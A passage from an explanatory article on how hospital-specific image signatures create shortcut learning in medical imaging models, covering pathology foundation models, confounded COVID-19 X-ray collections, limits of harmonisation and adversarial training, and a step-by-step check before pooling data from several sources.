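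The University of Chicago allows a more direct check because it was the only hospital whose breast cancer patients were mostly of African ancestry. Networks trained with the ordinary split wrongly assigned African ancestry to its other patients more often than networks trained without its slides did. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only three such patients.

A drop in the score can have other causes. Hospitals treat different patients, and some of the mutations are so rare that chance has a large effect. In colorectal cancer, few hospitals contributed slides, and the program couldn't always balance the groups. Splitting by hospital can also hide a real biological association that exists at only one hospital.

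Splitting the data this way gives a more accurate estimate, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. If label rates differ among the training hospitals, the network can still learn their signatures and will make the resulting mistakes at a new hospital. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how the outcome varies between hospitals and, if the variation is large, testing a model at individual hospitals before using it.

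### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Many researchers now start from the outputs of an existing network instead of training one on slides from scratch, and those outputs may already contain the hospital's signature. *Biased data, biased AI* describes a test on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. The outputs of DenseNet, a network trained on everyday pictures, identified the institution with 70% accuracy. The outputs of KimiaNet, which has the same design but was trained to recognise types of cancer in TCGA slides, did so with more than 86% accuracy. KimiaNet may have learned the institutions' signatures as a shortcut. But institutions also contribute different cancers, so features that better distinguish types of cancer would also help to identify the institution.

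Pathology foundation models are larger networks, trained on many slides, that researchers adapt to different tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduces a robustness index for them, based on the 50 images whose outputs are closest to those of a given image. The index is above one if these neighbours are more strongly related by cancer type than by medical centre. Only Virchow2 scored above one. All the models strongly represented the medical centre, and their outputs grouped images by centre more clearly than by tissue or cancer type.

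A classifier built on such a model won't necessarily use the signature, but because the signature is readily available, a small training set with unequal label rates could be enough to create a shortcut.

### When the label and the source coincide

In the worst case, every positive example comes from one source and every negative example from another, as in some early collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Suppose all the ill patients come from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B. A pale patch and a faint grid both appear in every X-ray of an ill patient, and neither appears in any X-ray of a healthy one.

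Perhaps the disease causes the patch and A's scanner causes the grid, but it could equally be the other way around. The training data would be identical in both cases, so any given method would produce the same model. A new X-ray with only the grid would show a healthy patient from A under the first explanation and an ill patient from B under the second, so the model's prediction would be wrong under one of them.

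A doctor would probably guess that the patch is the disease, but that guess would rely on knowledge of anatomy that isn't in the training data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the same point about adapting models to new datasets, which requires some overlap between the datasets or other assumptions.

None of the remedies avoids this problem:

- Equalising the files removes the grid only if someone already knows that it comes from the scanner.
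- Harmonisation can't tell the effect of the disease from the effect of the site, because the two always occur together.
- If adversarial training hides the source perfectly, the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.
- Splitting by hospital leaves only one label in the training set.

Researchers need scans of healthy patients from hospital A, ill patients from hospital B, or both from a third source, not just more ill patients from A and healthy patients from B. Scanning the same people at both hospitals would also show what each scanner adds to the image.

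### A check before pooling data

Researchers can use dataset classification to check for these problems before training a model on pooled data. The following procedure also uses the label rates, which determine whether a signature is likely to become a shortcut.

1. Count how often each label occurs in each source. If a label occurs in only one source, collect more data before going further.
2. Train a classifier to name the source, using equal numbers of images from each and keeping all of a person's images on the same side of the split. Do this separately for each label, so that the classifier can't succeed just by recognising the disease.
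3. Compare its accuracy with chance and with two simpler classifiers. One should receive only legitimate differences, such as age and sex, and the other only file properties, such as size and compression.
4. Calculate how well the source alone would predict the label. If the answer is clearly better than guessing, select or weight the examples so that the label rates match.
5. Equalise or harmonise what remains, then train a new source classifier. Check that known relationships, such as the one between brain volume and age, have survived.
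6. Train the intended model and test it on sources that it has never seen. If it does much worse than on new images from its training sources, look for a shortcut before using it.

Researchers should carry out step 6 even when the classifier in step 2 finds nothing, because a stronger one might still separate the sources.
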